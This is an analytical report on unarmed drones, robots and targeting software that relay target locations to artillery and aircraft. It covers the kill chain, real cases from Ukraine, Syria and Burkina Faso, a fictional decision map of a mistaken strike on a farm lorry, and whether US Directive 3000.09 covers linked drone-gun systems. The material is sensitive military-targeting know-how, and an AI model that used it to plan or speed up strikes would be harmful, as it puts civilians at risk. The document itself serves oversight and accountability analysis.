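# Responsibility and human oversight when unarmed autonomous systems pass target locations to armed units

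## What unarmed systems do in a strike

The system that locates a target in a military strike need not be the one that hits it. An unarmed drone, a ground robot, a radar or a piece of software can locate a possible target and pass its position to a gun crew or an aircraft many kilometres away, which then fires. A *relay system* is an unarmed system that sends another unit the position of a possible target, sometimes with a label, an image or a confidence score. The *firing unit* is the crew, aircraft, battery or weapon that fires on the location it receives.

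Aircraft were finding targets for artillery before computers existed. *Unarmed and Dangerous* (Holland Michel, 2020) quotes a German soldier at Verdun in 1916 who remembered an enemy aircraft following lone men while French shells kept pace with them. Today such aircraft can fly with nobody aboard, and software does part of the observing.

Armed drones get most of the public attention, but they were a small minority when Holland Michel wrote. Of the 95 countries with active military drones, 12 had confirmed armed ones, not counting single-use drones with a built-in warhead. In August 2014 a small camera drone appeared over a Ukrainian convoy, and the artillery fire that followed destroyed more than 200 vehicles. That same month an American armed drone fired at most four missiles at a house in Datta Khel, Pakistan, and killed five people. Four international news organisations covered the Datta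 Khel strike, while the attack on the convoy made no global headlines.

### The kill chain

Armed forces describe a strike as a *kill chain*, a sequence of six phases from finding a target to checking the result. An interruption at any phase stops the whole process.

| Phase | What happens | What an unarmed system can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Someone or something notices a possible target in video, radar returns or intercepted signals | The noticing itself |
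| Fix | The force works out where the target is, usually as coordinates | The measurement of position |
| Track | Sensors follow the target until the force attacks it or lets it go | Continuous watching, with updated positions |
| Target | Staff decide whether the target is worth attacking and choose a weapon | A ranking of targets, or a suggested weapon |
| Engage | The firing unit applies force | A laser spot to aim at, or corrections to the aim |
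| Assess | Staff judge what the strike did | Video of the aftermath |

Engaging the target is the only step in a strike that needs a weapon, and an unarmed system may have a role even in that step. Before it, the crew of an unarmed aircraft can judge who the potential targets are, as happened in a French operation in Burkina Faso in October 2018. The crew of a Reaper drone was searching for militants who had attacked police at a gold mine when it found a convoy of more than 15 motorcycles. The crew watched the convoy, concluded that the riders were terrorists and passed the location to two Mirage jets, whose attack killed more than 12 people. The Reaper was unarmed, as France did not arm its Reapers until January 2020.

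Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story built on real technology, divides the sequence differently, into data, surveillance, identification, selection, strike and assessment. In the story, a surveillance drone's software classifies four figures loading trucks as military-aged males based on their size and gait, and an analyst soon recommends a strike. The drone has supplied a description of the figures as well as their location, and the description can be wrong even when the location is right.

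### Unarmed, non-lethal and autonomous

A machine can be unarmed, non-lethal or autonomous without being either of the other two, though people often confuse the terms. "Unarmed" describes what a machine carries, "non-lethal" describes its effect on people, and "autonomous" describes how much it does without a person.

Unarmed drones can contribute to deaths. A jamming drone carries no explosive, and its immediate effect is to cut a radio link or blind a radar. But the US Army classes electronic attack as a form of "fires" alongside artillery, and Holland Michel cites a warning in an Army manual that cutting off essential services could lead to civilian deaths. A jammer can also blind air defences so that bombers get through. A spotting drone has even less direct effect on people, but the artillery battery it spots for may kill dozens.

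Whether a system is autonomous is a separate question from whether it is armed. The French Reaper was unarmed but hardly autonomous, because a human crew flew it remotely. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A relay system never engages targets, so it falls outside that definition no matter how much of the selecting it does. US policy on autonomous weapons also exempts unarmed platforms. A *decision support system* is software that gives people information or recommendations for a decision, in this case whether to use force. These categories can mislead when systems are combined. If a drone picks targets automatically and a munition attacks whatever location it receives, with nobody checking in between, the pair behaves as an autonomous weapon system even though the drone alone is not one.

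### How a finder helps a shooter

Sending coordinates is the simplest method. A drone crew watches the target on video, reads off its position and transmits it. The crew can also guide a pilot to the target by describing landmarks. Some drones send their video straight to the firing unit. In a 2013 test in California, a Gray Eagle drone transmitted pictures to the cockpit of an Apache helicopter more than 100 km away, and the Apache's crew used them to coordinate artillery fire. Pictures help because coordinates go out of date when a target moves. Holland Michel notes that aircrews who fly to a moving target with only a position and a description may strike less precisely than crews who can watch it all the way.

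Artillery spotting adds a feedback loop in which the drone reports a location, the battery fires, the drone's camera shows where the shell landed, and the observer sends back a correction. Software can instantly calculate the distance and bearing between the impact and the target, which sped up the process in US Marine Corps exercises. In Ukraine, Russian artillery could fire accurately on a target only about 10 to 15 minutes after a small drone identified it, according to a US Army handbook that Holland Michel cites. Russian units sometimes used two drones, one flying high to find targets and another flying low to direct the guns.

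A drone can also mark a target with a laser. Its operators hold the beam on the target, and a bomb, missile or shell from another platform steers towards the reflected spot. By one US Air Force count, American Predators and Reapers did this for other aircraft more than 1,660 times between January 2010 and February 2017. A drone that marks a target takes part in the attack, because the weapon follows the spot wherever the operators point the laser. Britain's defence ministry has acknowledged this in its own practice, saying that its drones mark targets for other countries' aircraft only when the strike complies with the Royal Air Force's rules of engagement.

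*Cueing* means directing a person's or another sensor's attention to a possible target. Some airborne radars detect every moving vehicle across hundreds or thousands of square kilometres, but they can't show who is driving, so the radar cues a drone with a camera. An intercepted phone call can also cue the drone, and analysts then compare the person on video with known photographs. Australian defence researchers modelled a sequence that began with such a radar and took 54 minutes from first detection to strike. A cue becomes dangerous when someone later in the sequence treats it as an identification.

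Holland Michel lists six roles that support strikes: laser marking, target acquisition, artillery spotting, teaming with crewed aircraft, carrying communications between units, and electronic attack. His best evidence that these roles matter comes from Afrin, in northern Syria, where Turkey fought Kurdish forces in 2018. Over four months, Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones found targets for other weapons in strikes that killed 680 people, or 17 percent of the recorded casualties. The drones' own weapons killed 449, or 11 percent. Both numbers are based on official figures that Turkey's state news agency published, and a government has reasons to overstate enemy deaths. The TB2 can also carry weapons, so Afrin is evidence about the role of finding targets, not about unarmed aircraft specifically.

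In April 2018 the American manufacturer AeroVironment demonstrated an automatic handover in which a Puma, a hand-launched surveillance drone, passed a target, a fast-moving boat, to a Switchblade, which is a *loitering munition*. A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles and then dives onto its target with a warhead. Holland Michel reports that the automatic handover significantly shortened the targeting cycle, but he gives no times and does not record what, if anything, a person had to approve. The manufacturer's demonstration against a single boat shows that the handover can work but does not establish its error rate.

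Holland Michel thought some of this could be good for civilians, because better information about a target and more exact guidance onto it could help a force that wants to obey the laws of war. But he also warned that long surveillance creates false confidence. In 2016, for example, American Reapers watched a Syrian base for two days before jets killed more than 60 Syrian soldiers whom the observers had mistaken for Islamic State fighters.

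### Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine has since taken these roles to a much larger scale. Ukraine's forces share a digital map called DELTA, which combines drone video, satellite feeds, sensor data and reports from front-line troops. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that the volunteer-founded group Aerorozvidka began it in 2015 and that it had reached every level of the armed forces by August 2025. It has about 250,000 users, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«دلتا»... «العين الرقمية» لأوكرانيا في حربها التكنولوجية مع روسيا*, which draws on an investigation by *Le Monde*. DELTA also includes programs that calculate artillery trajectories and distribute tasks among units, so in principle a drone crew can send a position to a gun crew entirely within the platform.

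Users add more than 8 million objects to the map each month, and DELTA hosts more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to the defence ministry figures in Censor.NET's *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system* (2026). A built-in program called Avengers can detect enemy targets in the video automatically. In November 2026 the ministry said Avengers processed more than 100,000 streams a month. If both stream figures are counted the same way, which is far from certain, Avengers examines roughly one stream in twenty and leaves the rest to people.

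Finding targets is at least as common as striking them. Between March and 1 October 2026, Ukrainian drone operators filed nearly 3.6 million reports on reconnaissance missions and just over 3 million on attack missions, according to the ministry figures in UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026). These totals don't show how many attacks began with a separate reconnaissance drone, because attack drone crews also find targets themselves.

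The evidence for the strikes is better than for most wartime claims. The ministry's monthly count of drone hits rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, and Averre describes how troops upload video of each strike for specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, to check. Units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for new equipment, which gives them a reason to film everything but also to claim as much as they can. A verified hit means that the drone struck the target its crew had chosen, but a video of an explosion may not show whether they chose correctly.

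Russia works from an older idea, the "reconnaissance-fire complex" that Soviet theorists described in the 1980s, which joins sensors and guns in one fast cycle against targets near the front. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) finds that Russian units in eastern Ukraine routinely completed their kill chains within minutes in 2014 and 2015, which fits the handbook's figure of 10 to 15 minutes. The concept worked much less well in 2022, when the full-scale invasion exposed shortages of munitions and gaps in surveillance. Such speed evidently depends on supplies and conditions as well as on the drone.

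Russian forces have since recovered and expanded the method. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), which draws on fieldwork with Ukrainian brigades, reports that by August 2025 Russian forces were using drones to search systematically for Ukrainian radars, command posts, artillery and drone pilots. The forces then attacked what they found with artillery, rockets, glide bombs and small explosive drones. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans stress that the drones complement Russian artillery and have not replaced it.

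### The Maven Smart System

The main American system, Maven, has no sensors of its own. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to detect and track objects in surveillance video, which its aircraft were collecting faster than people could watch it. Cameron Stanley, now the department's AI chief, has described the original aim as using AI to "tip and cue" the right systems so that analysts would not have to stare at a screen for 16 hours a day. The Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, now covers much more of the kill chain than cueing.

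DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* describes Stanley's public demonstration of Maven in March 2026. The software merges many data feeds on one map. When a user clicks on an object, it becomes a "detection" and moves into a workflow. The system then proposes courses of action and helps identify the best weapon or aircraft for the target. Once the user selects an approach, the same system carries it forward to action. Maven is therefore both a decision support system and a relay system, since the target's location passes through it from sensor to firing unit.

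Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025, and that every US combatant command used Maven by September 2026. The claims about its performance are less well supported. Stanley, who runs the office responsible for the software, says that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes with targets already detected. He gave no figure for how many detections are correct.

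The most repeated figures come from the war with Iran in early 2026. The Pentagon said that US forces struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, a pace that Singh, in *How AI is reshaping modern warfare*, attributes partly to AI systems, citing the *Financial Times*. An essay in War on the Rocks uses another widely cited figure, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, to calculate that each targeting decision took about 86 seconds. This calculation assumes that decisions are made one at a time, but many teams work at once, and planners draw up target lists long before a war begins. A former US official told the *Financial Times* that one site struck in Iran may have been on such lists for years. Nobody outside the military knows how long any person spent on any one target. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that viewers of Stanley's demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running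 the war.

### ASGARD and Lattice

Britain's ASGARD network connects the army's sensors, commanders and weapons. The government has set aside £1.8 billion for the wider "Digital Targeting Web", according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). In January 2026, the defence ministry named 26 companies that will develop the software.

Lattice is command-and-control software from the American company Anduril. The fullest public account of how it works concerns a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025. The account is second-hand, as *Killing By Code*, from the campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes other reports. In that exercise, Lattice provided a mesh network, in which devices pass messages to one another without a central hub, while software from the German company Helsing identified targets. The targets then went to another system, PRIISM, for legal review, an estimate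 of the harm to civilians and the choice of a weapon.

ASGARD currently keeps a human *in the loop*, where a person must approve before the system proceeds, rather than *on the loop*, where the system proceeds unless a person stops it. But journalists at a ministry briefing learned that the network could technically run without human oversight, and insiders did not rule out allowing that if legal and ethical considerations changed. Chris Cole, director of Drone Wars UK, argues in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) that faster targeting erodes oversight and will inevitably kill more civilians. The ministry says the programme supports decisions by personnel. Cole's claim that more civilian deaths are inevitable goes further than the evidence on ASGARD, which so far comes from exercises.

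The speed claims come mostly from General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army. In July 2025 he said that a targeting sequence that once took hours or days now took seconds or minutes. In June 2026 he said that ASGARD had cut a corps's planning cycle from 72 hours to one and would let the corps strike up to ten times as many targets in a day, as Digi24's *Un moment «tanc versus cal» al secolului nostru* reports. Neither claim confirms the other, because a corps directs tens of thousands of soldiers and its planning cycle is different from the time between seeing a vehicle and firing at it.

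The clearest British example of a relay system comes from Haraka Storm, an exercise held in Kenya in November 2026. Two tracked GEREON robots made by ARX Robotics identified targets and sent the information to the ASGARD network, according to *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (West, 2026). *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the robots served as forward scouts and that the network also linked them with Helsing's HX-2 attack drones. West notes that the tenfold gain in Szondy's headline is ARX's own figure. It means little without the starting time, and it measures only speed, not whether the locations were correct.

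## Mapping the decisions between detection and firing

Several decisions come between a drone's first detection of a vehicle and the firing of the first shell, and software may make some of them. Anyone judging a relay system needs to see all of these decisions, which a *decision map* lists in a table. Each row shows who or what makes one decision, on what information, and who can still reverse it. The map describes how the system should work before it is used, so that after a death an investigator can compare it with what happened.

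### The decisions that come before the search

*The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) gives a good reason to start the map before detection by showing how decisions at several levels of command influence one another. It pictures the process as an iceberg, with the strike as the visible tip. The Spanish edition, *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza*, published in 2023 by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), sets out the full chain of 24 stages.

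| Level | Stages | What people settle |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 2 | Whether to intervene, and with what aims |
| Strategic | 4 | Military objectives, permitted types of target, a civilian casualty threshold, rules of engagement |
| Operational | 7 | Which targets to propose, validate, rank and approve, and what weapons to use |
| Tactical planning | 5 | Mission details, contingency plans, equipment, the crew's briefing |
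| Tactical execution | 6 | Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess |

The last row is the kill chain, so 18 of the 24 stages come before anyone starts looking for the target. Some of them directly affect what happens later. One example is setting the civilian casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a commander needs permission from a higher level. If software labels a civilian vehicle as military, the estimate of civilian casualties may be zero, and a junior officer can then decide on the strike without that permission.

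UNIDIR calls its picture simplified. The picture takes much of its vocabulary from Western doctrine and leaves out troops who fire in self-defence or in direct contact with the enemy. Most maps of a relay system can leave out some of the 24 rows but need to include the earlier decisions that set the system's limits.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites the 24 stages to argue that military command has no single moral decision maker. Software that only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile can lead people further down the chain to use force. The paper also distinguishes *prior control*, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from *real-time control*, exercised during it. Prior control leaves more time to think but relies on older information. A map should therefore record when each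 decision happens, because a commander who approves a type of target days in advance knows nothing about the particular vehicle that later appears.

### How many candidates become one target

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as a process in which people and machines apply successive sets of criteria to a pool of candidates until a few remain. In NATO's *deliberate targeting*, which deals with targets known in advance, political leaders first decide what kinds of target are eligible. Staff then propose candidates, test the intelligence on each, check whether an attack would be lawful, and rank the ones that pass. A commander approves the final list. Just before the attack, the attacking unit must obtain *positive identification*, meaning reasonable certainty that the person or object it is about to attack is a valid military objective.

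*Dynamic targeting* deals with targets found or selected too late for the longer process. It applies the same kinds of criteria, but more quickly and less formally. A drone's report of an unexpected vehicle goes into dynamic targeting, so the earlier stages have considered only the type of target, not that particular vehicle.

Sari also separates identifying a target, which produces information about it, from selecting it in the narrow sense, which commits someone to a course of action. Sari counts at least five meanings of "identify" in the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, from a sensor noticing an object to a legal finding that forces may attack it. When a drone labels something "military vehicle", it has usually only matched an image to a stored profile, so an officer who treats the label as a legal finding is misreading it.

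Sari cites Ekelhof's observation that a single intelligence source can sometimes be enough for positive identification without showing that the object is a lawful target. If a map of the decisions records only "positive identification obtained", it therefore omits the basis for the identification, which is the most important part.

### The worked example

The following strike is fictional. An army expects enemy rocket launchers to move through farmland. A commander draws a search area and sets an alert threshold of 0.80, so an unarmed drone will automatically report any vehicle that its software gives a score of 0.80 or higher for being military. About 400 vehicles pass beneath the drone that day, and it reports six.

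One of the six is a farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes, parked beside a barn, with a score of 0.86. The drone sends the lorry's correct location, the incorrect label "military vehicle" and the score to battle-management software, which assigns the target to an artillery battery. The drone supervisor is responsible for four drones and has another one's video open. The approving officer sees a symbol on a map with the label and score, but no video, and approves the strike. The battery commander receives the coordinates and an order to fire. Seven minutes after the detection, the battery fires and kills two farm workers in the lorry.

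| Decision | Who or what makes it | On what information | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a military vehicle looks like | The developer, through the choice of training images | Training and test images, few of them of loaded farm vehicles | The developer, with an update; the commander, by not using the system |
| Where to search and what score triggers a report | The commander | Intelligence about the area; the developer's test results | The commander, at any time |
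| Whether this lorry matches | The drone's software | Camera images | The drone supervisor, by checking the video |
| Whether to report it | The drone's software, automatically | The score and the threshold | The drone supervisor, by withdrawing the report before the battery fires |
| Which battery gets the target | The battle-management software | Position, label, and which batteries are free and in range | The approving officer |
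| Whether to attack | The approving officer | Map symbol, label and score | The approving officer, until the battery fires |
| Whether to fire | The battery commander | Coordinates and the order | The battery commander, until the shells leave the guns |

The easiest way to build such a table is to start at the shot and work backwards, asking at each point what someone or something had already settled. This reveals decisions that nobody experiences as decisions. In the example, a threshold the commander had set hours or days earlier triggered the report of the lorry, without anyone deciding to send it.

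The table also shows that the drone's software did most of the narrowing. It reduced 400 vehicles to six, and the approving officer then said yes or no to those six. If the software had missed a rocket launcher among the other 394, the officer would not have known.

The information column should list what each person had on the screen. In the example, the drone supervisor could open the video but did not approve strikes, while the officer who approved strikes had no video. A description of the system might truthfully say that a human supervised the drone, a human approved the strike and video was available, even though nobody could both view the video and approve the strike. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms used mainly in disaster response, similarly argues that what operators see has already been filtered, scored and ranked, and that they can keep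 formal responsibility after losing the practical means to interrupt.

The last column can easily overstate people's ability to reverse a decision. To reverse one, a person needs the authority, a reason to doubt it, a working link to whoever acts next, and enough time. The battery commander has the authority to refuse, but coordinates and an order give no reason to suspect that the target is a farm lorry. Three people in the example had formal authority to stop the strike after the detection, but only the drone supervisor could have seen the pipes.

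### Direct and indirect harm

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare what happens when the two kinds of system make the same mistake. They call the risk from an autonomous weapon direct, because if it identifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. The risk from a decision support system is indirect, because a person must believe the false identification and act on it before anyone is harmed.

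By this test the worked example is a case of indirect risk, because two people had to act between the software's error and the battery firing. The distinction helps designers choose safeguards. Most of the protection against an autonomous weapon's errors has to come from limits set in advance and a way to stop the weapon, while protection in decision support depends on whether people can challenge or disregard the software's output.

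An indirect risk can be as large as a direct one. Suppose a drone sends 100 false reports. An autonomous weapon with no other safeguard would attack all 100. If an officer rejects 60 of them, 40 remain, and if a battery commander independently rejects 60 percent of those, 16 remain. If the officer approves everything and the battery commander has no means of checking, all 100 lead to strikes, as with the autonomous weapon. The second check also adds little when both people rely on the same label, because whatever misled the officer will probably mislead the battery commander too.

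Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision support system can become an autonomous weapon in practice when its operator passively approves what it recommends. Their example is Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly recommends targets in Gaza. A person formally authorises each strike, but the reported process favours speed and puts few obstacles between recommendation and attack. A map of the decisions can only show where to test whether a given officer's approval is a real check.

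The contrast also blurs when a system's connections or operating mode can change. According to Blanchard and Bruun, some experimental programmes link decision support software to fire-control systems, so that it can cue a weapon automatically. The American Patriot air-defence system can change category when its mode changes. In manual mode an operator decides whether to engage the target, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it without the operator. The missiles and radar are the same in both modes, so a reviewer can't classify the system from its hardware alone.

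Decision-support software can also contribute to civilian deaths even when it identifies the target correctly. If it wrongly shows an area as empty of civilians, it can lead an officer to approve a strike on a real rocket launcher beside an occupied house. A map of these decisions should therefore include any software that estimates who else is nearby, even if it never proposes a target.

### Four ways to connect the drone to the gun

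The same drone and artillery can work together in four ways, which differ most clearly in what happens if nobody acts.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | Who or what settles on this particular lorry |
|---|---|---|
| A person sends the location | The report stays with the drone crew | The drone supervisor, then the approving officer |
| The machine sends, a person approves | The report waits | The software proposes it and the officer decides |
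| The machine sends, a person may veto | The gun fires | The software, unless the officer objects in time |
| The machine sends to a weapon that fires by itself | The gun fires | The software |

**A person sends the location.** The drone supervisor, who has the pictures, must look at the lorry before sending its location and might notice the pipes. But people also make mistakes. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. Human operators made most of those misidentifications. Software may also have drawn the supervisor's attention to the lorry, in which case the machine still did most of the selection.

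**The machine sends and a person approves.** The worked example uses this arrangement. If the officer is distracted or the radio link breaks, the report waits, whereas under a veto it would go through. The weakness is that the person may receive a conclusion without the evidence for it. Sending the video with the label would change the map's information column but not who decides.

**The machine sends and a person may veto.** The strike goes ahead unless the officer vetoes it in time. If the officer is busy with another report when the time runs out, the lorry is hit even though nobody decided to hit it. Work describes air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis, in their automatic modes, as human-supervised autonomous weapon systems. Their designers had a strong reason to include those modes, because a large missile raid can overwhelm human operators, but a lorry parked beside a barn creates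 no such emergency. On Work's account, a gun that fires automatically once the time for a veto has passed already counts as an autonomous weapon. If a gun crew must still decide whether to fire, the map needs another row and the classification may change.

**The drone sends target locations to a gun that fires by itself.** This is the pairing that behaves as an autonomous weapon system, although neither the drone nor the gun is one alone. The gun doesn't qualify because it only hits the coordinates it receives and doesn't select targets.

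Sari explains why it makes sense to treat the drone and the gun as one system. In military usage, a weapon system includes the weapon and the components that directly enable it to work, which can include sensors, computers and communication links. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has moved towards similar wording in its June 2026 draft, which covers one or more weapons combined with "functionally integrated technological components" that together can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. That description doesn't require the component that selects the target to carry the explosive, so an unarmed drone can be the part that makes the whole system autonomous.

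This does not follow for every drone that sends data to an automatic gun. The draft excludes cases in which the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or group of targets. If an officer had already chosen a particular rocket launcher, and the drone only updated the launcher's position for the gun, a person would have selected the target. Such links have also existed for decades; Work notes that SAGE, an American air-defence network from the late 1950s, could eventually send updates directly to the firing units. People could also disagree about when two machines are "functionally integrated". This is harder to decide for a drone that reports to a shared map used by dozens of units than for one that works with a single battery.

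Some governments worry that a force could escape a definition like this by adding a person who approves everything. Sari calls the concern valid and responds by reading "selection" broadly and looking at which tasks the people and the machines each perform. A decision map records those tasks. If an officer sees only a symbol and a score, the map would show that the officer approved the attack and the software chose the lorry.

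A map is accurate for only one configuration of the system. If the system could technically run without human approval, as ASGARD could, the map needs a separate row for the decision to switch approval off, with the name of the person who can make it.

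## Working out which rules cover the system

Most rules on autonomous weapons apply only to weapons, so after mapping the decisions, a reviewer must determine whether the relay system counts as a weapon or part of one. The answer can change if the connection between the drone and the gun changes, even when both machines stay the same.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

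Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must confirm, among other things, that realistic tests support the system's reliability, that its design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior approval, but they still need testing and a legal review. Some supervised autonomous defences, such as those that protect a manned base from a missile raid, are also exempt from the senior approval. The deputy secretary of defence can waive that approval when the military need is urgent.

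The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, "whether autonomous or semi-autonomous", or to systems that are not weapon systems. The first exclusion covers a spotting drone, and the second probably covers targeting software such as Maven. Yet its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy to find, track and identify potential targets and to cue operators to them, which is most of what a relay drone does. The directive therefore covers an armed drone that does this work, but not an unarmed drone that does it for a gun 20 km away.

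Jamming drones are harder to classify. The directive covers "non-kinetic" force, meaning force that works without physical impact, so a jamming drone may count as a weapon even though it carries no explosives.

### When a linked drone becomes part of a weapon

The directive relies on the US military's dictionary to define "weapon system". That dictionary has long defined it as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to be self-sufficient. A battery can't hit a target beyond its crew's sight unless someone or something locates it, so a spotting drone arguably belongs to the battery's weapon system. But the battery also needs maps and radios, which aren't autonomous weapons, so the dictionary definition alone doesn't settle whether the drone counts as one.

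A developer's lawyer could apply the exclusion to each machine separately. The drone is unarmed, so the directive excludes it. The gun fires at coordinates it is given and doesn't select targets, so it isn't autonomous, and the directive separately excludes unguided munitions, which include ordinary artillery shells. On this reading, a drone and a gun that together find and attack a lorry, with no person between them, would not need senior approval.

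The better reading treats the drone and the gun as one system when the drone's report is enough to make the gun fire. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and the definition doesn't require the component that identifies the target to carry the weapon. Senior review also covers changes that make an existing weapon autonomous, and connecting a gun to a drone in this way looks like such a change. Under the narrow reading, a developer could avoid review by moving the camera and recognition software from a munition to a separate aircraft, even though the danger to people on the ground would be the same. The plain wording of the exclusion still supports the narrow reading, because it makes no exception for unarmed platforms linked to weapons. A military department that is unsure whether a system needs approval can ask the Pentagon's Autonomous Weapon Systems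 Working Group, and should ask before the machines are connected.

If a person is in the chain between the drone and the gun, the classification depends on whether that person selects the target. Under the directive, choosing "a particular formation of enemy tanks" in advance counts as selecting a specific group, but choosing a general class or a particular model of tank does not. In the worked example, the officer who approved the lorry as a target therefore selected it, at least formally, while the commander who set the search area and the alert threshold did not select any target.

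Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that falls between these. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person selected them. The same doubt arises when an officer approves a vehicle as a target, and the relay drone updating its position loses sight of it behind a barn and then reports a vehicle on the other side.

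A reviewer also needs to know what the system could do in its other modes. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide on each engagement. Under the directive, a weapon is exempt from senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which its makers or users intend it to work autonomously. An army therefore can't claim this exemption by requiring an operator's approval today if it has built in a mode that skips approval for later use.

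### Arguments about the exclusion

There is a reasonable case for leaving unarmed platforms out of the review. Armed forces use them for mapping, rescue, weather and routine surveillance, and most of their reports never lead to a strike. If three senior officials had to review each platform twice, they would have less time for the systems that can kill without a person. The reviews could also delay sensors that help crews avoid harming civilians. If a person actually examines each report before a strike, that person and the rules on the weapon already provide a safeguard.

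The opposing argument is that targets are now chosen outside the munition. *Defining Autonomy*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and directs weapons should count as an autonomous weapon system. Its proposed definition covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. The essay also urges the US military to start experimenting with autonomy at once to keep up with Russia, so its definition is not a plea for caution.

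That definition would cover a drone whose reports automatically fire a gun, but not the strike on the farm lorry, because an officer approved it. CSIS also claims more broadly that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include the drone in the lorry strike, but also software that schedules fuel deliveries to the battery, and no review could examine so many systems carefully.

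The exclusion makes most sense for a drone whose crew looks at the evidence and decides what to report, and no sense for one whose report automatically triggers a gun. The directive has no category between these, but a lighter review could apply to any unarmed system that labels or ranks targets for people who can't see the underlying evidence.

### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and then to review it every year. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and no public report of a new version had appeared by 5 December. The 2023 text, with its exclusion, is therefore the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished a new one without publishing it, so a reviewer inside the department should confirm which text is in force.

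A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, with six questions about the planned changes. He warned that a hurried revision could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). In two questions that went beyond weapons, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, and who was responsible for reducing civilian harm from decision support systems. The 2023 directive does not address either issue for software outside its scope.

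In Congress, the House version of the annual defence bill would instruct the Pentagon to update the directive, and the Senate version contains more detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Senate text's passage through the full Congress as uncertain.

In April the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revision of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, a new chapter describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that fast warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely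 autonomous systems". The chapter also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine doesn't provide those guidelines.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter concerns the future. For a relay system, the change would mean that a report goes ahead unless somebody stops it, instead of waiting for approval. Doctrine doesn't cancel the directive, so an attack system that worked this way would still need senior approval if the drone and gun count as one weapon system.

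### What still applies to an excluded system

Even when a drone is excluded, the officer who approves a strike and the crew that fires must obey the law of war and their rules of engagement. The department's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, also apply to AI that isn't part of a weapon. Two are especially useful to a reviewer. "Traceable" calls for methods and data sources that people can audit, and "governable" calls for a way to switch off a system that misbehaves. A 2021 memorandum added six Responsible AI tenets for putting the principles into practice.

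The tenets have much less force than the directive's approvals. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of them for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, told NPR that they were a memo and not a department instruction. The review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, was published on 14 October 2026 and is one of the few sources on how well the weaker rules work.

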